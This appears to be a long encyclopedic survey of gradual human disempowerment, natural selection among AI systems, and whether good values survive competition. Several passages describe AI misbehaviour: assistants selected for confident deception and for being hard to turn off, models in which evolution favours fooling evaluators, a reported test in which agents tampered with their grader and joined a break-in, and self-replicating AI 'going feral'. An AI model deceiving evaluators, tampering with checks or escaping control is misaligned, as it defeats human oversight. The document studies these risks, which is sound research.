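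Jedlička cites the writers as an early sign of organised resistance, and notes that today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to take different paths. Because the European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, he thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. Rivalry between states could narrow these differences, but a country that wants to keep people in control only has to keep pace with its rivals.

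Jedlička's alternative is a "social singularity", his term for an upheaval that people's expectation of advanced AI causes before the technology arrives. He imagines a bloc of companies and workers who depend on AI facing a radical movement of people it has displaced. Such a conflict might halt the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, or it might give governments a reason to automate their police.

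The paper attaches no probability or date to its scenario. It quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave about 40% for a broader set of outcomes that included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. These are personal judgements about different events, and neither follows from the paper's argument. The lack of a timescale also makes the argument hard to refute, because a defender can always say the loss is still to come.

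### Attempts to model and measure the process

Later researchers have tried to make the idea more precise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a chain of events in which capable AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford to live and lose their autonomy. This covers only absolute disempowerment, so it leaves out people who would live comfortably on capital or transfers.

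*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) focuses on individuals instead. As AI gets better at making decisions, people hand over more of them, until anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets worse results. *Who's in Charge?* qualifies this: deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful if it distorts how people see the world, what they value or how they act. The study also predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. Early disempowerment could therefore be hard to spot, because the people who use AI best would be gaining influence.

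Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and of popular content that it produces. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation to gauge whether people can still understand it. Some of these measures would be ambiguous. Tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and a board that adopts an AI's proposal after seriously debating it has kept more control than one that approves a human consultant's plan without reading it.

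*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework, even for military AI alone. It suggests that forecasting from regular measurements might eventually detect a loss of control before the worst effects arrive. Deliberately testing human oversight is another option, but a commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warned that such tests would miss institutional reasons for failure, such as officials who notice a problem but do nothing for fear of liability.

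### What the available indicators show

A falling labour share is the most obvious warning sign, but it is easy to misread. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered the share could make workers richer. This result assumes competitive markets, and the paper warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital. In the United States, most of the decline since 2000 happened before chatbots existed. The share also does not measure who makes decisions. Workers who receive 55% of income and sit on company boards may have more control than workers who receive 60% but have no board seats.

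Adoption figures are just as ambiguous. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from under 4% in late 2023 to about 10% in the autumn of 2025. A more broadly worded question then produced a much higher number. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it drafts emails with AI or lets AI choose its suppliers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that labour's share of income will fall steeply once AI can do all essential work, but describes the economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

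Young workers may be affected first. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the gap. If AI is the main cause, employers need fewer beginners, which fits the prediction that companies will stop training people before machines can fully replace them. The decline provides little evidence about political influence, since young people without jobs can still vote.

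Evidence on delegation is the most relevant, but there is the least of it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users handed its chatbot a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months, but most of those users could still reject the result. A better measure of control would be how often people overrule an AI on important decisions and whether overruling it changes the outcome.

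## Natural selection among AI systems

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems had no aims of their own, because it only requires institutions to stop needing people. Competition might also change the AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the systems that spread most widely will tend to be ones that put their own spread ahead of human interests. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His argument has five steps:

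1. AI systems differ from each other, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. These are the conditions for natural selection, and strong competition may make selection a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems are therefore likely to be selfish.
5. If they are also more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

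Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself. Similarly, suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will do better whenever a crime is profitable and hard to detect, and other companies may copy it.

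This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI as selfish when it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. This breadth makes it easier to accept that selection favours selfishness, but it weakens the argument's last step, because a system can be selfish in this sense without seeking power or resisting correction.

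### Parents, copies and deaths

Lewontin's three conditions, in the general form Hendrycks uses, do not require reproduction. Later versions only have to resemble earlier ones, so a company that trains a new model from scratch still passes on traits if it reuses an earlier model's design, data or training tasks.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a trained model as the organism. A parent is a model from which developers make another, for example by training it further or by training a new model on its outputs. Running the same model for more customers makes more copies of it. A model dies when its developer withdraws it, but its line continues if a successor has inherited its traits. Training a single model is more like an animal's growth than like evolution, because it involves no population of competing models.

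Selection can also act on how people set up their assistants. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each compare their assistant with a randomly chosen peer's and may adopt the peer's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if both assistants earned the same and about 73% if the peer's earned more by the largest possible margin. A profitable set-up can therefore spread without anyone training a new model.

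AI systems meet these conditions, but so do many harmless products. Hendrycks himself gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer died out while rivals imitated Chrome, and few people would call the surviving browsers selfish. Whether selection produces dangerous AI depends on which traits it favors.

### Darwinian spaces and domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum for Darwinian evolution. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places populations along several dimensions instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. The dimensions include how accurately traits are copied, whether small changes in traits cause small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an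 individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that vary, copy themselves accurately and adapt in small steps are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, while an empire that grows without definite births is a marginal case.

AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, so a useful trait can spread even if the line of systems it first appeared in does not. They can also redesign a system from scratch instead of making small changes. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what they want and can choose both which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep matters more than the choice of what to try. Even if every change were random, intelligent selectors could take development in a direction that blind selection would not.

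Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding. Dogs met all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but many breeds became meek and obedient. They therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad definition that includes breeding to show that selection will act on AI, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds mainly for blind selection.

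The accusation is fair, but it does not show that AI will be safe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred fighting dogs, that an army could select AI for lethality, and that competition between companies can have results nobody intended. But they point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and accidents ruined reputations.

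AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and even its makers do not fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding heredity, although their crops sometimes turned poisonous. But a poisonous potato makes people ill fairly soon, so growers know which plants to discard. Domestication offers less protection against harms that take years to appear or whose cause nobody finds.

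### One assistant, two accounts

Suppose a company regularly updates its AI assistant by testing several candidates, releasing the one with the highest user ratings and building the next version from it. Two candidates each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one admits that it doesn't know and the other gives a confident wrong answer. Users give one point for an answer they believe and nothing for an admission of ignorance, and they deduct *k* points for an error they catch. If they catch a share *d* of the errors, the overconfident candidate's lead is

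20 × (1 − *d* − *k* × *d*)

If a caught error lowers a candidate's score by four points, the overconfident candidate wins unless users catch more than a fifth of its errors. The company wanted a useful assistant, but its method partly selects for one that only seems useful.

Hendrycks expects this kind of result, and lists appearing useful and being difficult to turn off among the traits likely to spread. If customers connect one version to their payroll and accounts, they may keep it long after they would have dropped one that was easier to remove. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend it and the assistant has no desire to survive.

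On Boudry and Friederich's account, the company is a breeder who can change the selection criteria. It could pay experts to check answers, which would raise *d*, or penalise errors more heavily, which would raise *k*. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that people select AI for usefulness, and argues that this selection makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. On this view, the danger is that chatbots will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

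In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry makes the stronger claim that a deployed chatbot has no stake in deception because its propagation does not depend on deceiving anyone. This may be true of a single conversation, but it is not true across successive versions of an assistant if misleading answers raise ratings and ratings determine which version the next one is built from. Successive versions can become more misleading without any of them acquiring a wish to survive or dominate. The example therefore supports Hendrycks's claims about deceptive behaviour more than his claims about power-seeking.

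### An experiment with a simulated market

Selection can also change a trait that the selector neither rewards nor penalises. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), populations of 20 AI agents spent 25 rounds solving arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.

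Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other ignored errors but charged one unit for each token of output, a token being a word or part of a word. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. At the start, the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. A third condition had no payments and replaced two agents at random each round. The averages over ten runs per condition were:

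| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy did not affect payment in the token market, but it collapsed because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The agents could not have planned these outcomes, because they did not know the payment rules and received no feedback.

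The rise under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have tended to produce more careful instructions. If so, selection explains only part of the improvement in the market with fines for errors.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents did not trade or communicate. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which they already knew length and accuracy were linked. They did not test whether deception or resistance to shutdown would spread. They also wrote the rules for choosing parents, so the experiment was a form of breeding. The market that fined errors shows that breeding can work well when the selector checks the right thing.

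Selection does not always favour ruthlessness. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could give resources to each other and the top half survived each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. In a tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a forgiving agent from Anthropic outperformed a less forgiving one from OpenAI. But these results concern cooperation between AI agents, which could also cooperate at people's expense.

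### Mathematical models of selection under human control

AI systems may evolve to deceive people even when people control their reproduction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each system receives. Fitness does not always rise in this model, because a system might design successors less fit than itself. But fitness does approach the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of unchanged copies. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of genuine capability, evolution selects for both deception and capability.

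Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but an objective measure can still leave out what people care about. The charge for tokens in the simulated market was objective, but accuracy fell sharply with that charge in place. Harris's model omits communication between AI systems and their ability to adapt their designs to human behaviour.

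Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI that helps people. Their answer is that helping can work like insurance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI instance that serves people leaves two copies in an ordinary year, while one that works only on its own replication leaves three. In one year out of ten, a shared failure stops them all, and people restart only the instances that served them. A line with no helpful instances grows fastest until the first failure, then dies out. If a share *f* of the line is helpful, its average growth factor per year over the long run is

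(3 − *f*)^0.9 × *f*^0.1

This is highest when *f* is 30%, so selection favours a line that helps people some of the time. If a tenth of the unhelpful instances also come back, because people restart them by mistake or they can restart themselves, the best share falls to 20%. If a quarter come back, it falls to zero. In Lo and Zhao's full model, selection likewise favours no help at all if people's accuracy in rewarding helpful systems falls below a threshold or if AI independence rises above one.

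People may also stop rewarding the right systems, because each person is better off leaving others to check which AI deserves help, as with punishing cheats. Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for people to survive. However, if AI cannot recover without people, human decline also weakens AI, and under the model's assumptions AI then cannot drive the human population to zero.

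Penalties that are too weak do not discourage unhelpful behaviour, and penalties that are too strong can make evasion a better strategy than compliance if evaluators make mistakes. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test is evidence that agents can work against their evaluators, but not that selection made them do so. The model's conclusions about selection remain theoretical, and nobody has measured its thresholds in real systems.

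### Escaping domestication

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could favour self-preservation and dominance. They call this "going feral", by analogy with domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

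The dispute is about how close AI systems are to feral evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the evolutionary methods that AI developers use today domestication, because people set the goals and decide what to copy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay precautions against irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts that principle in general but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

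According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, a paper by biologists warns that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select for ways to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The comparison holds only if the systems that escape pass that ability on to their successors. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable test for when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls on its replication. Without one, it is hard to show how far today's systems are from reproducing outside human control.

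### Two AI-run states

Selection can also act on the organisations that use AI. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state is devoted to meeting its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful. It might then take over its rival and eventually dispense with its own people.

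Competition could favor less generous governments even if every AI system were perfectly obedient. Suppose two states start with equal output and earn 20% a year on whatever they reinvest. The first spends half its output on its people and grows by 10% a year. The second spends a tenth and grows by 18%. After 30 years, the second state's output is about eight times larger. If it conquers the first state, or if other governments copy its budget to keep up, the less generous policy spreads. Domesticating the AI systems doesn't prevent this, because selection is acting on the governments' policies, and both governments already control which systems they copy.

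People need not become poor in this example. After 23 years, a tenth of the rival's output is worth more than half of the devoted state's, so the rival's people are better off if the two populations are the same size. This may not last, since a third state that spent nothing on people would grow faster still, at 20% a year. But if keeping people comfortable took only a thousandth of a state's output, that state would fall less than 2% behind the third state in a century. The pressure to abandon people therefore depends on how much output their welfare takes and whether a small lead is enough to defeat a rival.

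The safeguards that made flying safer would be weaker here. The people in this example have little economic leverage, unlike passengers who could switch airlines, and no regulator has authority over the two states. But international rules did contribute to air safety, so rivalry between states does not rule out common standards.

The same selection could happen among companies. According to Scientific American, the more immediate danger is likely to come from partly automated organisations, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations and research. The owner may want to dominate even if the AI does not. If such owners win more contracts and buy up rivals that are more cautious, their way of using AI will spread, even if their systems only follow orders.

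## Whether good values survive competition

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, some owners might win more often than others because of what they wanted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined this possibility in 2025, distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what they value. A farmer who works her own land to feed herself combines all three. Automation could separate them, with machines doing all the work while people's values still direct it.

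Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete people at almost every kind of work eventually. But in the ForeCast podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, he points out that highly competitive machines could still work for the things people care about. An assistant might negotiate for its owner, guard her property and earn money for her to spend on a garden or a school.

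Human values could still be at a disadvantage. Building an AI that reliably pursues them may cost extra, though better engineering could remove that cost. Human values may also rule out profitable actions, such as deceiving customers, and better engineering can't remove that disadvantage.

### Bostrom's two bleak futures

Bostrom describes two futures in which competition eliminates what people value while technology keeps advancing. In one, the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, people are uploaded by scanning their brains in fine detail and running models of them on computers. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Researchers also learn to isolate single mental abilities and connect modules from different minds. An upload that rarely uses arithmetic or language can then rent a module for it when needed, and can even hire one to scan its goals and make its personal decisions. Uploads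 that insist on thinking for themselves spend more to get the same result, so they gradually lose ground.

The society that remains might contain structures far more intelligent than any person, but no one conscious. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for human beings and would close without regret if they served no one. He worries that such a society could be immensely rich and have no one in it to benefit, not that its minds might be made of silicon.

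This outcome depends on whether minds can be split efficiently into separate modules. A language module, for example, might have to fit an arithmetic module so closely that the best bundle is about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to rely on it. The human mind's design may be best only for biological brains, which cannot copy their parts or exchange signals at high speed.

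In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but spend their lives on the drudgery that fitness now requires. How bad this would be depends on one's theory of welfare. Selection might favour workers who enjoy drudgery, since they would need fewer breaks. If so, a hedonist would have to say their lives went well. On an objective list theory, they would still lack friendship, art and most other things that make a life good.

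Consciousness might survive if it served as hard-to-fake evidence of a mind's quality. But Bostrom doubts whether play and art will keep that role, and his doubts apply to consciousness too. Even if future minds did make hard-to-fake displays, these might be as dull as a toad's croak.

### Falling behind while growing richer

Bostrom calls agents who stay conscious and keep interests like these "eudaemonic", and says they could be outcompeted in two senses. They could lose their resources to rivals and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

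Suppose that a eudaemonic group and a group that seeks only growth each start with one unit of wealth. The eudaemonic group spends more on enjoyment, so its wealth grows by 2% a year, while the growth-seekers' wealth grows by 3%.

| Years | Eudaemonic group | Growth-seekers | Eudaemonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19 | 27% |
| 300 | 380 | 7,100 | 5% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 2.6 million | under 1% |

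After a century, the eudaemonic group is about seven times richer than at the start. Nobody has taken anything from it, and its members may never feel that they are losing.

The eudaemonic group suffers once resources run out. If only 10,000 units exist, the two groups will have claimed them all after about 310 years, and the eudaemonic group will permanently hold less than 5%. Without the rival, it would eventually have had everything. Bostrom calls such an outcome a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents keep all their property, because of the opportunities they would lose. This is persuasive if every additional good life matters as much as the last. People who mainly want their own community to flourish might be content with 460 times their original wealth, provided they could keep it, but Bostrom doubts that they could hold off much stronger neighbours in the long run.

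### Burning the cosmic commons

Competition can also destroy the resources that everyone is competing for. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Robin Hanson modelled colonists who spread from star to star, using the resources they find to build and launch new probes. The colonists who first reach new territory descend from those who travelled fastest and stopped for the shortest time. Selection at the frontier therefore favours spending resources on the next launch over building anything that lasts, and the colonists may leave little behind.

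Carlsmith treats such a race as negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than an available alternative. Suppose two civilisations want the same ten galaxies, each worth 100 intact, and a civilisation that races burns 40% of every galaxy it takes. If both race, each gets five galaxies worth 60 apiece, for a total of 300. If both go slowly, each gets five worth 100 apiece, for a total of 500. If only one races, it takes all ten and gets 600, while the other gets nothing. Each is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a binding treaty that kept them from racing.

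An arms race has the same structure, and both problems can be solved by an agreement that the parties can enforce. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to verify. But distance makes a treaty between space colonists harder to enforce. A response to a violation would take a million years to reach a colony a million light years away, so the founders would have to build restraint into their probes before launch. If restraint failed in even a few probes, their descendants would tend to reach the frontier first.

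### Copying a rival's strategy

Good values would face a deeper disadvantage if they lost even when nobody wasted anything. The usual reason to expect otherwise is the strategy-stealing assumption, named after a proof about games such as Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then copy that method, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

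The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in a 2019 essay, "The strategy-stealing assumption", building on an earlier argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose AI systems with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% and are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI systems, and people will keep about 99% of the total. The argument requires influence to be flexible, so that people can gather it first and decide later how to use it.

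Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing against a machine that maximizes paperclips. Both need energy, factories and security. The utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the end, then make happy minds instead of paperclips.

Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could fail, starting with the difficulty of aligning AI. If people cannot get AI to work for them, they cannot copy a rival that uses AI well. Carlsmith focuses on failures that would remain even if people solved that problem.

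Moral constraints are the most familiar example. A state that refuses to threaten civilians cannot copy a rival that wins concessions by doing so. A method can also undermine the goals of whoever uses it without breaking any rule. If the most productive economy depended on minds that suffered, a machine that values only paperclips could adopt it without giving up anything it values, while a utilitarian would be creating the suffering she wanted to prevent. Carlsmith doubts that the success of liberal societies so far gives much reassurance, since history has tested few of the possible political systems and only for a short time.

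Good values may also involve protecting people, who are fragile. They need food, air and safety from disease, so a rival that cares only about machines could release a pathogen without fear of retaliation in kind. Even if the rival never attacks, sheltering people uses resources that a rival without that burden can invest.

Another possible disadvantage is the effort a group must put into selecting, teaching and checking its successors if it wants them to share its values. If this made its yearly growth factor 0.1% smaller than that of a group that didn't care, it would fall behind by a factor of 2.7 after a thousand years and almost 150 after five thousand. But the indifferent group would not hold on to any particular values, so its wealth would be used for whatever its successors happened to want, good or bad.

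Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and people who act without much thought may beat people who stop to reflect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that caution could be a serious handicap in a race to launch space probes. He also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of altered space expands at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If a small group could trigger it, people with good values could lose everything even if they controlled nearly all resources.

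These examples show that the assumption fails for some possible rivals. Carlsmith admits this is easy to show, because he can choose whichever rival would do best against good values. Actual rivals might have scruples of their own or fragile things to protect. The assumption could still be a good approximation if rivals with an advantage rarely appear.

### Why a treaty may not stop locusts

Carlsmith worries most about a rival with what he calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A machine that valued paperclips would stop at some point to make them, but a rival with locust-like values would have no other use for a galaxy than to burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner.

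A small gain in speed matters a great deal over long distances. If a slower civilisation had a head start of a million years, locusts travelling 1% faster would overtake it after about 100 million years and reach everything beyond that point first. The speed of light limits this advantage, because no rival could be more than about 0.1% faster than a civilisation already travelling at 99.9% of light speed.

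Locusts have little to gain from a treaty that would end an ordinary race, because they care only about how many galaxies they consume and how soon. In the example with ten galaxies, if both sides travel slowly, the locusts get the same five galaxies as in a race, only later, so they have no reason to sign. Carlsmith adds that the other side's restraint would not shame or persuade the locusts into similar restraint.

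Carlsmith goes slightly too far in saying that nobody can coordinate with locusts, because a partial deal might work. The other civilisation could offer them six of the ten galaxies in return for leaving four alone. Four intact galaxies are worth 400 to it, compared with 300 from a race, and the locusts would get six galaxies instead of five. But it would be giving them an extra galaxy in return for a promise they would want to break as soon as they had finished their six. If they were fast enough to take all ten, no such offer would tempt them. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith makes the more modest claim that anyone who wants to preserve resources bargains with locusts from a weak position.

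Locusts could emerge without anyone creating them deliberately. A company might pursue growth to fund research, then promote managers who love growth itself until few remember the research. If valuing growth for its own sake gives even a slight advantage, selection favours it over valuing growth as a means. The same could happen to a civilisation that entered Hanson's race reluctantly.

### Competing now and enjoying later

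The eudaemonic group that grew by 2% a year fell behind because it spent more on enjoyment, but people with good values don't have to spend early. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that spreading happiness to the stars is little harder than spreading to the stars at all. An altruist who cares equally about happiness now and in a million years can invest everything until the competition is over. Selfish people have more reason to spend early, since they want to enjoy their wealth while they are alive.

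If investments return 5% a year and an altruist reinvests all of it, her fund will grow about 17,000-fold over two centuries. The fund of a rival who spends two of the five percentage points each year will grow about 370-fold. Competition would then favour patience, which is compatible with very good values.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that people could safely invest first and enjoy the results later. More productive rivals might rob them or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Their own values might also change, and after a thousand generations of saving, their heirs might want only to keep saving. For the plan to work, any wealth lost to descendants who stopped caring about enjoyment would have to be offset by at least as much wealth from people who started caring about it again.

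In the ForeCast interview, the host imagines gardeners who know they will lose to industrialists if they only garden, so they build factories until they have secured some territory, then return to their gardens. Carlsmith agrees that this helps, but only if competing does not destroy what they value. They cannot later restore a galaxy they had to burn or undo suffering they had to cause. They also need to reach a point where they can safely stop competing, which depends on whether they can hold their territory against neighbours who never stop.

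### Holding a settled galaxy

In a comment on Carlsmith's talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Greenblatt says he thinks good values could probably survive competition. He puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, so doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. He agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence doesn't have the advantage, or while we don't know whether it does.

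The main reason for his view is distance. Whoever reaches a galaxy first can spend a small part of its resources on defence, while an attacker has to send everything across intergalactic space. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) adds that invaders have to slow down when they arrive. They cannot count on anyone at the destination to help them brake, so they must carry the fuel, and they need more energy at launch to accelerate that fuel. At speeds well below that of light, the rocket equation gives the burden as

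mass before braking ÷ mass after braking = *e*^(*v*/*u*)

where *v* is the ship's speed and *u* is the speed of its exhaust. If *v* is three times *u*, the fleet has to launch about 20 tonnes for every tonne that arrives. If *v* is six times *u*, it has to launch about 400. Near the speed of light, the burden is heavier still.

But a projectile that only has to hit its target needs no braking fuel, so destroying a settlement may take far fewer resources than capturing it. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge such an attack. Open space also offers few of the hiding places and natural fortifications that help defenders on Earth. An 80% estimate about such wars is at best an informed guess, since no one has fought one or built the weapons for it.

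Defensive advantage also protects locusts wherever they settle first. Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer, cites an analysis of intergalactic war by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which implies that civilisations will probably keep the galaxies they settle first. If so, patient altruists can stop competing within their own borders, but they can never take galaxies that others settled first. Greenblatt's 20% figure therefore makes sense only if locusts would settle little territory before anyone else did.

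### What a world of locusts would contain

Carlsmith warns that the word "locusts" makes the winners sound too simple. Real locusts don't plan, and a cancer dies with the host it kills, so both are poor competitors in the long run. Agents that took over galaxies would have to build excellent spacecraft, understand physics and solve new problems, and they would probably be far more intelligent than people.

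The locusts may or may not be conscious. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings has experiences, a world of locusts would contain a great deal of experience, and Bostrom's uninhabited society, in which no one is conscious, could not arise from such minds. The locusts might also differ widely from one another, as species do in a rainforest. But they could be conscious and miserable, and they would have no reason to spare anyone weak. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world much as they feel about wild nature, which some admire and others find horrifying.

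Such intelligent minds might discover moral truths, if there are any, and act on them. Carlsmith replies in the ForeCast interview that selection could still weaken their motive to do so. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which holding a false belief made an agent more powerful. Intelligence would tend to lead minds to the truth, but strong enough selection for power would favour those that held the false belief. Morality could be similar if acting on it made an agent less competitive. If competition ended before the moral motive disappeared, the winners might still use their resources well.

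### Values that competition produced

Millidge is more hopeful, arguing in a December 2025 talk that competition created human values and so could produce recognisable versions of them again. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients in water that varies little, yet no single species has taken over the ocean. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. An organism's traits also draw on the same limited energy, so no organism can be best at everything.

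The coexistence of many plankton species is good evidence that one perfect competitor won't replace everything else. It is much weaker evidence that anything valuable would survive, because many kinds of machine could coexist without any of them having anything of value.

Millidge's evidence about animals is more relevant. Many mammals show affection, play and curiosity, and something like anger at unfair treatment. He argues that affection supports mutual help, play and curiosity help animals explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Larger societies then turned the lessons of cooperation into ideas such as honour, charity and liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together. On this account, kindness spread because it was useful, and Millidge doubts that a life free of competition protects values, because traits that nothing selects for tend to drift at random.

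His conclusion holds only under conditions he sets out himself. Agents need opportunities for mutual gain and roughly equal power. They must be able to communicate, remember how others behaved and catch cheats. They must also find it too hard to calculate the best moment to betray a partner, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why equal power matters so much. With the earlier payoffs, two players who keep cooperating get 3 points each time they meet. A player who defects gets 5 once, but only 1 at each later meeting if the other player responds by always defecting. If *q* is the chance that they will meet again after each round, cooperating is better when

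3/(1 − *q*) > 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above one half. Now suppose the weaker player can neither retaliate nor leave. The stronger player gets 5 at every meeting by defecting, so cooperation never pays, however often they meet.

Millidge thinks AI systems might cooperate with each other much better than people do. They could share thoughts directly, inspect each other's code and send copies of themselves on distant missions instead of generals who might rebel. They might even merge into larger minds, as cells once merged into bodies. Because such a mind would have to attract members with different aims, its values might be closer to liberalism than to the pursuit of a single goal, such as making paperclips.

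Critics who discussed the talk online pointed out that none of this cooperation has to include people. Humans cooperate with each other but keep billions of animals on farms. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world that contained only corporations would have no one in it to care about. People would also be poor partners for AI systems because they lack the advantages that would make those systems good partners for each other, such as speed and direct access to each other's thoughts.

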